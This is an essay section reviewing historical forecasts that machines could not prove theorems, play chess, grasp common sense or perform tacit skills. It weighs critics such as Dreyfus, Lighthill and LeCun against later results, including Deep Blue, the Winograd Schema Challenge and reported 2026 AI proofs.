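Machines have overtaken Connes's forecast with the Riemann hypothesis, and they have produced an important new theorem about six decades after Simon and Newell's deadline. If Penrose doubted that a mathematical robot could prove hard theorems, those doubts have been overtaken too. The Riemann hypothesis is even equivalent to a P-sentence, the kind of statement to which he limited his argument. A program could search for an exception to the hypothesis, and it would run for ever if there were none.

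A defender of Penrose could say that the understanding still came from people. Penrose made a similar point in 1996, in reply to a critic who imagined a computer with a stored list of correct answers. He said that whoever compiled the list would need the understanding that the computer lacked. Claude learned from human mathematics and worked with a human mathematician. But no human text contained a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude cannot have looked it up. The practical forecast that machines could not match mathematicians still fails if understanding that people put into a machine lets it prove what they could not.

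None of this affects the argument in principle. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis rests on Lean's standard axioms, so it lies within a fixed formal system, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from finding such proofs. The theorem still limits Claude, and no list of machine proofs could show whether it limits human insight. Lucas also said that any system that got the Gödel question right would not be a machine "within the meaning of the act", a definition under which no machine could be a counterexample.

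### Choosing problems and building theories

People chose the most famous problems that machines solved in 2026, and the Clay Institute had listed several of them in 2000. Alpöge also chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a tool from calculus that fails for the whole numbers. By his own account, Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how many the proof required. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end of the work.

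There is slight evidence of machines finding their own questions. Anthropic says Claude failed in an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis but produced a different new result as an "unintended byproduct", which Claude offered to write up. This is the company's own account of one case, and recognising a useful by-product is easier than deciding what a field should work on next.

It is harder to judge whether the Riemann proof contains a new theory, because no one fully understands it. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of AI models, but it still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it does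 not prove. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said he was "super excited" by the proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. In Penrose's view, mathematicians care far more about the ideas behind a proof than about its symbols, and so far they lack most of the ideas behind this one.

The physicist Vishnu Jejjala says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that LLMs can carry out long, difficult arguments when the target is fixed and the criteria are written down, but that choosing the right physical principles is a different task. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof fits his description, since it extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, sees no comparable starting point for the mass gap. He guesses in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning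 fundamental physics is trustworthy* that a solution is "pretty far off", though he gives no date. The mass gap is therefore a better test of theory-building than the existence proof was.

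## Hubert Dreyfus on what computers could not do, 1965 to 1992

In his 1965 paper for RAND, Dreyfus based his argument on existing programs, whereas Lucas had used a theorem to argue that machines must have limits. Dreyfus asked why work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had slowed after early success. He concluded that people avoid the difficulties in all these fields by using three abilities that a digital program lacks: fringe consciousness, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerance of ambiguity.

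### Three human abilities

Fringe consciousness is a vague awareness of things outside the centre of attention, such as the ticking of a clock that we notice only when it stops. Dreyfus's main example is a chess player whose spoken thoughts Newell and Simon had published. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and then works through moves that might win it. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out", which is what chess programs do. He did not believe the player had found the rook by a fast unconscious search. If such a search were good enough to find the rook, he asked, why would the player then switch to a slow conscious one instead of waiting for the best move to come to mind?

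Dreyfus used the General Problem Solver to show that people tell the essential from the accidental. This program by Newell and Simon turns one formula into another by repeatedly reducing the difference between them. Newell and Simon compared its steps with the remarks of a person solving the same logic problem. At one point the person saw that a rule should have been applied only to the left-hand side, and went back to correct the mistake. Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in the program corresponded to this. Dreyfus concluded that the person had grasped what the rule was for. Newell, Shaw and Simon had also described a program that planned its proofs by ignoring minor changes to a formula. But before the program ran, they had sorted the twelve permitted rules into eight essential and four inessential ones, so Dreyfus credited the insight to them.

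Dreyfus illustrates tolerance of ambiguity with the phrase "stand near me". It can mean "press up against me" when said to a child in a crowd, or "stand one mile away" when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Listeners make the meaning only as precise as the situation requires. He thought a digital computer could not leave anything vague, so it would face a circular task in which it had to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix the meaning of any.

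Dreyfus argued that recognising complicated patterns takes all three abilities together. We recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles one we consider typical, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne.

### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities by how much they depend on these abilities. This is a shortened version of his table, with his forecasts added.

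| Area | Characteristics | Examples | Kind of program | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associative | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | Memory games, mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Depends on meaning and on unstated context; people learn from examples | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | "Totally intractable" |
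| Simple formal | Everything is explicit; people learn by rule | Nim, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Exact procedure, or limited search | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Explicit in principle, but too large to calculate completely | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics | Search guided by heuristics | Programmable "to only a small extent" |

A branch of mathematics is decidable if some mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it.

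Dreyfus claimed that non-formal activities were impossible for digital computers, but he did not extend this claim to other machines. His forecast for complex formal activities is harder to grade, because he did not say how much "a small extent" was. He also admitted that he could not set a limit on how closely clever heuristics might approach human performance. He was more definite about chess, arguing that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot" because a program has to discard some moves to save time, and one of these may be the winning move. He added that this was only a practical objection for a finite game like chess.

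### The game against Mac Hack

Dreyfus ended his review of existing programs with the sentence that caused the quarrel over chess: "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess ..." He was mocking Simon's deadline. His evidence included a 1960 game in which a ten-year-old beginner beat the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves.

Greenblatt's program, Mac Hack VI, was much stronger. In 1967 it entered human tournaments in Massachusetts and won a game against a rated player. That year it also beat Dreyfus in the game that Papert arranged. Papert described the game as a rout, but Simon later remembered it as a close game between two weak players.

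As Papert quotes it, the newsletter that reprinted the game used only the middle of Dreyfus's sentence, leaving out "Still" and the reference to the championship. Papert noticed that the shortened version is ambiguous, since "no program can" could mean that none yet does or that none ever could. The full sentence has only the first meaning, so Dreyfus had a right to complain. Papert had a better complaint, that Dreyfus repeated the story of the ten-year-old in a version printed in 1967, when it no longer fairly described computer chess.

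Mac Hack's win did not refute what Dreyfus had actually predicted, because many people could still beat the program and he had allowed that machines would make some progress at chess. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 refuted his forecast that this progress would be small. People could still win some games, as Kasparov did once in that six-game match, but the best programs have had no serious human rivals since 2006, when Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, lost a match to the program Deep Fritz.

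### Papert's rebuttal

Papert's memo of January 1968 was much ruder than anything Dreyfus had written, but it contains several good arguments. One is that Dreyfus kept mistaking his own inability to imagine a program for proof that nobody could write one. Papert answered the supposed circle of meanings with a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither number can be worked out before the other, but a schoolchild can find both. Adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. The example shows that things can depend on each other without trapping a program in a circle, which is all Papert needed to show. Words are much less precise than equations, though, and nobody in 1968 could have written equations for "stand near me". Today's translation networks do something similar with words.

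Papert also disputed the boundary Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had put checkers in the simple formal area partly because a program could explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". With Papert's average of seven legal moves per turn, a program would have to explore 7²⁰, or about 80,000 trillion, sequences. At a million sequences per second, this would take a computer about 2,500 years. Checkers programs could look twenty moves ahead only along a few forced lines, and chess programs could do the same. The games therefore differed in degree, and faster computers could be expected to reduce the difference.

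Dreyfus paid almost no attention to the speed and size of computers. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity of those of the 1950s might succeed where they had failed, and joked that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". This objection has held up best. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, and the neural networks that now translate and recognise faces need far more computation than anyone could have bought in 1965.

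But Papert was wrong about where success would come from. He thought intelligence would emerge from knowledge and well-defined operations on it. He dismissed researchers as "romantic" for expecting intelligence from machines that were "randomly connected, self-organizing, capable of growth or merely unintelligible". Success came from neural networks, which start with random weights that training then organises, and even their developers understand little of the result.

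### Could a robot play ping-pong?

Papert opened his memo by ridiculing Dreyfus for claiming that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus's actual claim was milder. In a September 1967 essay that Papert quotes later in the memo, he concluded that "the outlook is not very promising". He reasoned that an MIT robot took minutes to pick up a block, that a more flexible arm would need longer calculations, and that in ping-pong the calculations must finish before the ball arrives.

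Papert replied that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easier to program. The same robot had already caught a ball thrown to it. He thought someone could build a ping-pong player "dumbly" by miniaturising military technology, and he said he had started the ping-pong story himself, as a joke.

Engineers have built ping-pong robots since 1983, but none could rival highly skilled players until Sony's robot Ace, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026). Ace is an eight-jointed arm that tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court. In April 2025, under official rules and with licensed umpires, it won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI reports in *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) that Ace first beat a professional in December 2025,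 then beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026, including Miyuu Kihara, the world number 26.

Nature Asia reports that Ace can also return awkward shots, such as balls that bounce off the net. Humanoid robots are less independent. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, they had no onboard vision and relied on ten motion-capture cameras around the table, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). A robot that can play on a specially equipped court is also still far from being able to work in an ordinary kitchen.

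Dreyfus's doubt about speed no longer holds now that Sony has built Ace, though he gave no date and the outlook did stay poor for decades. Papert was right that speed was not the real obstacle. Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026) that it would be "very easy" to build a machine that wins by hitting the ball faster than anyone could return it. Sony kept Ace's speed and reach close to a skilled athlete's so that it would have to win by playing well. Winning that way took until 2025, and the method was not the kind of programming that Dreyfus or Papert had in mind. Peter Dürr, who led the project, says in the same article that "there's no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis". Ace learned by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a program tries actions and adjusts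 itself according to how well they turn out.

### When machines did what the table ruled out

Each year below is the first in which a machine clearly did the task. Some are debatable, because Dreyfus rarely said how well a machine would have to perform.

| Task | Dreyfus's area | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a typed page | Simple formal | Before 1965 | Companies already sold machines for standard typefaces, as Dreyfus's forecast allowed |
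| Reading print in varied typefaces | Closest to non-formal | 1976 | Ray Kurzweil introduced a reading machine for blind people |
| Proving theorems in undecidable mathematics | Complex formal | 1996 | A program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s |
| Chess | Complex formal | 1997 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov |
| Riddles | Non-formal | 2011 | IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where many clues depend on wordplay |
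| Recognising distorted patterns | Non-formal | 2014 | Google researchers reported a network that read the hardest distorted-text puzzles, which websites used to keep programs out, with 99.8% accuracy |
| Go | Complex formal | 2016 | DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players |
| Translating natural language | Non-formal | 2024 | Machines outranked professional translations in four of the language pairs at WMT |

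Quiz clues are not quite riddles, so a strict reader might prefer a later year for that row. Chatbots now answer riddles too, but their training data may have included the famous ones, as with Bar-Hillel's pen example.

Dreyfus was wrong about chess and theorem proving. Deep Blue and McCune's program relied on fast search and on rules people had written, the approach he expected to stall. A chess program did not need to zero in on promising moves as a person does, because it could examine far more moves.

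Go has far more legal moves than chess, and programs that relied on search and hand-written rules remained weak at it. AlphaGo used one neural network to pick promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, then searched ahead from the moves it had picked. This is close to Dreyfus's description of a human player who zeroes in and then counts out. The networks learned from games, some between people and many that the program played against itself.

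Machine learning also produced the successes with distorted text and translation, and Watson combined it with hand-written rules. Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not come near human performance at translation or at recognizing distorted patterns, but he was wrong to infer from their weakness that no program for a digital computer would.

### A computer "of an entirely different sort"

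Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in the non-formal and complex formal areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the only existing prototype was the human brain. He was still wrong about chess, because chess programs made significant progress without such a computer. Whether he was wrong about the non-formal area depends on whether a neural network running on digital chips counts as a computer of a different sort.

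His plain wording suggests that it is not. In another essay from 1967, which Papert quotes, Dreyfus said that he was arguing only against "a certain kind of computer: the digital computer", and not against all intelligent computers, since the brain is one. The chips that run neural networks are digital in this sense. Dreyfus conceded that a digital machine could in principle imitate a brain by solving the equations for the brain's physics and chemistry, but nobody knew the equations, and solving even the simplest would take "a prohibitive amount of time". Neural networks avoid that difficulty because they do not copy the brain's chemistry, and their units are simple enough for a digital chip to calculate billions of them.

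Dreyfus has a reasonable defence, however, in a distinction he drew in the same passage. He wrote that a digital computer solving the equations for some other device is processing information *about* that device, not the information that the device itself processes. By the same reasoning, a chip that runs a neural network is only multiplying numbers, none of its instructions is a rule about faces, and the network recognises the face. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon's hope for a computer that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". That description fits a neural network well, as does the entry in Dreyfus's own table that people learn non-formal skills from examples.

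This defence works for his explanation of why symbolic programs failed, but not for his forecast. A neural network on a digital chip is still a program for a digital computer, and his table lists "None" as the kind of program that could handle riddles or translation. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, had already run a simple neural network, the perceptron, on an IBM digital computer in the late 1950s, but Dreyfus did not discuss it in 1965. If "an entirely different sort" covers any program that does not work by explicit rules, then the success of such a program on a digital computer could not count against him.

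His later remarks support both readings. In their 1988 essay on the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, Hubert and his brother Stuart Dreyfus welcomed the revival of networks. They thought networks might show that people act intelligently without a theory of the world in their heads, as Hubert had argued against symbolic AI from the start. Someone who argues that neural networks fulfilled his prediction can cite this essay.

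The brothers also doubted that networks would succeed. A network can generalize from the same examples in many ways, and they argued that it might generalize as people do only if it shared the brain's size and structure, and perhaps a human body and needs. In 1992 they illustrated this with a story about an army network that seemed to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned to recognize the lighting. The story may be a legend, but later networks have made mistakes of this kind. Also in 1992, Dreyfus published *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his 1972 book. He ended its introduction by saying that a device enough like us to learn and act in our world seemed at least as unlikely as one that captured human intelligence in symbols.

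So Dreyfus did not regard the neural networks of his day as the machines he had been waiting for. LLMs have since learned to translate and to answer riddles without a body or any needs of their own. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that LLMs learned from text written by people with bodies and needs, and so acquired the human sense of what matters. That is plausible, but it would still mean that the machine itself does not need a body to do these tasks.

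### What Dreyfus got right

The case for Dreyfus rests mainly on what he said about the programs of his time. He saw that programmers were doing much of the thinking themselves, for example when they decided which rules of logic were essential, and that people understand a sentence by using facts and purposes it does not mention. He was also right that good chess players depend on recognising what is important in a position. In 1973 Simon himself, with William Chase, published experiments in which a master remembered positions from real games far better than a beginner did, but lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Simon attributed the master's advantage to a large store of familiar patterns, which a computer could in principle hold too.

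Dreyfus also made a useful positive forecast in 1965, writing that a player who could zero in on a promising area and then have a machine count out the alternatives "would be a formidable opponent". Kasparov tried this in a 1998 chess match against Veselin Topalov, in which each player used a computer. For some years, people with computers could beat computers alone. Dreyfus did not foresee that machines would become so strong that a human partner could add little.

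In a study of famous AI predictions, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, though he was an outsider with no evident training in AI. They credited him in particular with predicting that the optimism of 1965 would fade and with understanding why ambiguity would be hard for computers. They thought he went wrong by pushing his conclusions to extremes and not foreseeing that researchers would invent new methods.

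Dreyfus predicted that some tasks would be easy for computers, some hard and some impossible. He was wrong to treat the hardest tasks as impossible, but machines mastered the tasks in an order fairly close to his. They read typed pages first, mastered theorem proving and chess in the 1990s, and mastered riddles, distorted patterns and translation after 2010. However, they read varied print earlier than his scheme suggests and mastered go later than riddles. A skeptic who rejected everything would also have looked wise during a slow decade, but would not have predicted any order. With so few tasks, the pattern is only modest evidence that Dreyfus understood what made a task difficult.

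### Lighthill and Weizenbaum

Two other well-known critics of the 1970s made fewer forecasts. James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, reviewed the field for the Science Research Council, which funded much of Britain's university research. In *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973), he divided it into automation, computer models of the brain, and robot building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He expected that over the next 25 years automation and brain modelling would merge with neighbouring subjects, while the work meant to connect them would fade. He blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. In a televised debate the same year, he argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage.

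Lighthill's forecast looked fairly good in 1998, when the 25 years it covered ended. AI had split into specialities, and nobody had built a general-purpose robot. But his report contributed to cuts in British funding, so, as with ALPAC, slow progress in Britain is weak evidence that he was right. After 1998, the two subjects he expected to separate came together, because neural networks, which began as models of the brain, became the main technique of automation. His doubt about general-purpose robots has held up longer, since no robot can yet do ordinary housework reliably in an unfamiliar home.

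Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues mainly that computers *ought* not to do certain jobs, such as those of judges and therapists, even if they can, which is a moral claim that no later machine could prove wrong.

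Weizenbaum predicted that speech recognition would be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large companies could afford it, and he feared that they would use it to listen in on conversations. His fear of surveillance was reasonable, but he was badly wrong about the cost, since speech recognition now comes free with a phone. He also held that a computer's intelligence must always be alien to human concerns, because a computer does not grow up with a human body among other people. Chatbots now give advice about grief and marriage that many people find helpful. Weizenbaum could have answered that people had found ELIZA helpful too. But he did not say what a machine would have to do to prove him wrong.

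## Common sense as a predicted permanent barrier, from the 1970s

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows about the everyday world but rarely says. Davis and Marcus (2015), a computer scientist and a cognitive scientist, illustrate it with silly-sounding questions, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad and whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. From the 1970s, many critics doubted that machines would ever have this knowledge, and thought that without it machines could not understand language or act sensibly outside a laboratory.

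The skeptics' main argument was that nobody could write common sense down. Bar-Hillel had already objected that people know infinitely many facts. Everyday rules also have exceptions that nobody can list in full. The rule that birds fly, for example, fails for penguins, newly hatched robins and birds in small boxes. Which facts matter also depends on the situation. In an example from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true but useless to a thirsty person, though it might interest someone who wanted to keep the refrigerator completely dry.

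### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to tell a program what an action leaves unchanged without listing each unchanged fact.

Suppose a robot is in a room with a table, and a programmer writes a rule in logic that if the robot pushes the table to the window, the table is then at the window. The rule implies nothing about the rest of the room, so the program can't deduce that the walls are still white. It would need another rule that pushing a table doesn't change their colour. The programmer could add such rules, but with 100 actions and 1,000 facts about the room, there are 100,000 combinations to consider, and in nearly all of them the action doesn't change the fact.

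The obvious remedy is a default, which tells the program to assume that every fact stays true unless a rule changes it. When someone moves the table, the program then correctly keeps the walls white, but it also leaves the cup in midair where the table used to be. So the programmer adds a rule that objects on a table move with it, which is wrong for a lamp with a short cord and for a cup on a table that someone jerks away.

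By the 1990s logicians had found compact ways to state such defaults, so the problem in its narrow sense is largely solved. Davis (2017), in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, surveys attempts to express common sense in logic and still calls the general problem very difficult. Philosophers had meanwhile used the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a program can find the few facts relevant to its task without first examining all the irrelevant ones.

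### Winograd and Flores

Around 1970, at MIT, Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that could discuss and rearrange a simulated world of toy blocks. It did well partly because that world contained so little. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Flores argued that computers cannot understand language.

Winograd and Flores argued in part that a program can respond only to what its programmers thought to represent. That fairly described SHRDLU but not LLMs, since nobody chose in advance the facts and distinctions LLMs would use. If the goal is to hold a sensible conversation, they were right that hand-built representations would not achieve it, but wrong that computers could not. They also argued that using language means taking on commitments to other people, as when making a promise, and that a machine cannot be responsible for anything. This part of the claim is untestable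 as worded, because no chatbot's answers could count against it, however good they were.

### Cyc

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat thought researchers could overcome the barrier by writing common-sense knowledge down. In July 1984 he began Cyc (from "encyclopedia") at an American research consortium. His staff used a logical language to enter facts and rules, such as the rule that every vertebrate has a mother. To deal with context, they divided the rules into "microtheories", each of which had to be internally consistent but could contradict the others.

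Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand to prime the "knowledge pump", Cyc would learn by reading and by running its own experiments, according to a passage quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). Critics expected Cyc to fail. Dreyfus argued in 1992 that much of common sense is skill rather than a body of facts, and that a larger database would only make the relevant facts harder to find.

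The project's figures suggest that Cyc never began to teach itself. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about a million hand-written rules, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, gives totals after 40 years of 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is 15,000 rules per person-year. These figures are rough, and not everyone on the staff was writing rules, but the rate should have risen far more if the program had started learning on its own.

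Cyc did find uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the Cleveland Clinic was working with it to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and Cyc was supposed to give its reasons for choosing each patient, but people had to add new medical information first. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", while Liu finds no evidence that it had general intelligence and complains that the company behind it was secretive. The critics' forecast about Cyc has held up, but it applied only to Cyc's method, and Cyc's failure does not show whether machines can acquire common sense in some other way.

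### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test of common sense based on an example in Winograd's thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". In an earlier version, women asked for the permit, and Winograd observed that a translator into French would have to know who "they" were because the French pronoun has a gender (New York University's *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* gives both versions).

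A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large. A reader knows that an object has to be smaller than its container, so "it" must be the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" must be the suitcase.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern wanted questions whose answers would be obvious to any reader but that a program could not answer by a shortcut. They therefore excluded a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They also excluded one about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text.

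The pairing was meant to defeat the remaining tricks. A program that always picked the nearest noun would give the same answer to both sentences of a pair, so it would get exactly one right. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so this trick would score 50% on average, the same as guessing. To do better, a program had to respond to the one word that changed, which seemed to require knowledge of things like trophies and suitcases.

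In an email to Davis in February 2011, Hofstadter predicted that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for these sentences without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve the test.

### From guessing to 90%

For some years the designers seemed to have chosen well. At the only contest, in 2016, six systems tried 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from published writing. The best scored 58%, and the organisers awarded no prize and held no second round, according to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

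The table shows later scores on the original schemas. The last column corrects for guessing. If a program can work out the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random between the two answers for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of s suggests that it worked out 2s − 1. The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the others come from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022).

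| | Score | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| First system better than chance, 2018 | 57.1% | 14% |
| May 2019 | 72.5% | 45% |
| November 2019 | 90.1% | 80% |
| People | About 95% | 90% |

Both 2019 systems were language models trained on large amounts of text and then on thousands of practice sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Such a model can choose an answer by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase" and comparing the probabilities. As Hovy had expected, a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, led the work on the May system.

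Kocijan, Davis, Leora Morgenstern and others then wrote a retrospective on the test. They call its defeat "sobering" and say they were wrong to assume that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. They think Hofstadter was right and that there was still little evidence that language models could reason consistently well about everyday matters.

The people who set the test decided, after a machine passed it, that it had measured something else. It is fair to be suspicious of that, but they give reasons that anyone can check, and some of these hold up better than others. One is that 37 of the 273 sentences could be solved by word association after all. In one of these, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. This doesn't explain much of the score. The best system got about 246 sentences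 right, and even if those included all 37 easy ones, it got about 209 of the other 236, or 89%.

Kocijan and colleagues also cite a study in which Yanai Elazar and others attributed the models' high scores to lax scoring, flawed sentences and leakage from the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for all these, the models did much worse. But leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2019 another model scored 89% on a set of unpublished schemas. Kocijan and colleagues add that Elazar's team analyzed only models trained specially for the task, not the later ones that didn't need such training.

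Their best argument is that a few hundred sentences can cover only a little of what people know. Only one of the schemas, for example, involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs. A model could also use a fact to interpret a pronoun but fail to use it for anything else.

### LeCun's table

Davis and Marcus wrote in 2015 that progress on common sense had been "extremely slow". This was a fair description of the field, and they did not say that progress would stay slow. In a later article, *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, they took the same view of newer systems.

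Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, went further in 2022. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called projects that write down all the facts "basically hopeless" and said that learning from text would not work either. He gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. The object obviously moves with the table, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this. He therefore said that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

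LeCun's example is essentially the cup from the frame problem, and his prediction failed within a year. ChatGPT came out that November with a model trained on text, and when people asked it the question, it said the object would move with the table. One correct answer is weak evidence of wider understanding, and the interview itself has since become a text that explains the matter. But LeCun's premise was doubtful from the start. Physics textbooks explain how friction carries a block along on a moving surface. Text can also imply what it never states, as with Bar-Hillel's toy box. In many stories a waiter wheels in a trolley and then pours the tea, so the teapot must have arrived with the trolley.

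LeCun's better argument in the same interview was that text contains only a tiny part of what people learn by watching the world. By that argument, a model could be right about tables and teapots but wrong about situations that people rarely describe.

### Newer tests

Researchers have since built harder tests. One of the first, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 sentences in the style of Winograd's, written by paid online workers. People score about 94% on it, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of its sentences flawed, so the last few points of the score may mean little.

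Three other tests cover more than pronouns. SimpleBench consists of written trick questions about objects, space and social situations. VSI-Bench uses questions about distances, directions and routes in a video of a room. IntPhys 2, from Meta, tests whether models can tell physically possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen.

| Test | People | Best model reported, with date |
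|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench (text) | About 84% | About 42% in 2024, about 76% in late 2025 |
| VSI-Bench (video of rooms) | About 79% | About 45% in December 2024 |
| IntPhys 2 (video of events) | Nearly perfect | Most models near 50%, the score for guessing, in June 2025 |

The SimpleBench figure for people comes from only nine volunteers. Still, the gap between people and models shrank from about 42 points to 8 in little more than a year, so the two video results may not describe the models of late 2026. They do show that models which already wrote fluently about rooms and falling objects could not reliably judge what the videos showed.

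Social common sense looked less difficult. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on standard psychological tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs and indirect requests, but worse at noticing tactless remarks. Further trials suggested that it could usually infer what the speaker knew but avoided committing to an answer. The tests used short written stories, so they provide little evidence of whether it could judge the mood in a tense room.

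### What fell and what is still in dispute

The prediction that machines would not be able to answer common-sense questions in writing has proved wrong. Chatbots can answer questions about carrots, pins and polyester, and they usually interpret a question about water in the refrigerator as coming from someone who wants a drink. Nobody gave them a list of exceptions. The critics had not asked for perfection, and chatbots still make silly mistakes, as people do.

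The claim that machines lack a robust understanding of unfamiliar physical situations is still in dispute. LeCun now puts it in terms of actions, saying in Gamble's *AI for the Real World* that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of what they do. That is too strong, since a model that answers that the cup will move with the table has predicted a consequence. Brown University (2026) reports his more careful position that safe action requires a "world model", a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action, which lets it compare plans before acting.

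Kocijan and colleagues suggest testing this by giving machines new tasks through verbal instruction, instead of thousands of small questions of one type. A machine with common sense should be able to use the fact that a large object won't fit in a small container whether it is reading about a trophy, watching a film in which people pack, or loading a van. If a robot packed a stranger's suitcase as sensibly as a ten-year-old, that would be strong evidence against the critics. Failure would be weaker evidence for them, because the robot might have common sense but lack the dexterity to pack.

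## Economists' predictions about driving and other tacit skills, 2003 to 2015

Critics had doubted that anyone could write down what people know through common sense, and in the 2000s economists extended this doubt to the skills people use at work. They took the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is skill that people exercise without being able to state the rules they follow. Driving was one of Polanyi's examples, because nobody can acquire a driver's skill by studying the theory of the motor car.

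Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) extended Polanyi's point about people to machines in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They wanted to explain why American employers who adopted computers also used more college-educated workers. They reasoned that a computer carries out stored instructions that fix its action in every case, so it can take over a task only if somebody can write the instructions. They called such tasks "routine", for example moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. A task is non-routine if nobody understands its rules well enough to put them into code. By this definition, driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque are non-routine, although most adults find both easy.

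| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive tasks | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing others |
| Expected effect of computers | Replace workers on a large scale | Make workers more productive |
| Manual tasks | Picking or sorting, repetitive assembly | Cleaning buildings, truck driving |
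| Expected effect of computers | Replace workers on a large scale | Little effect either way |

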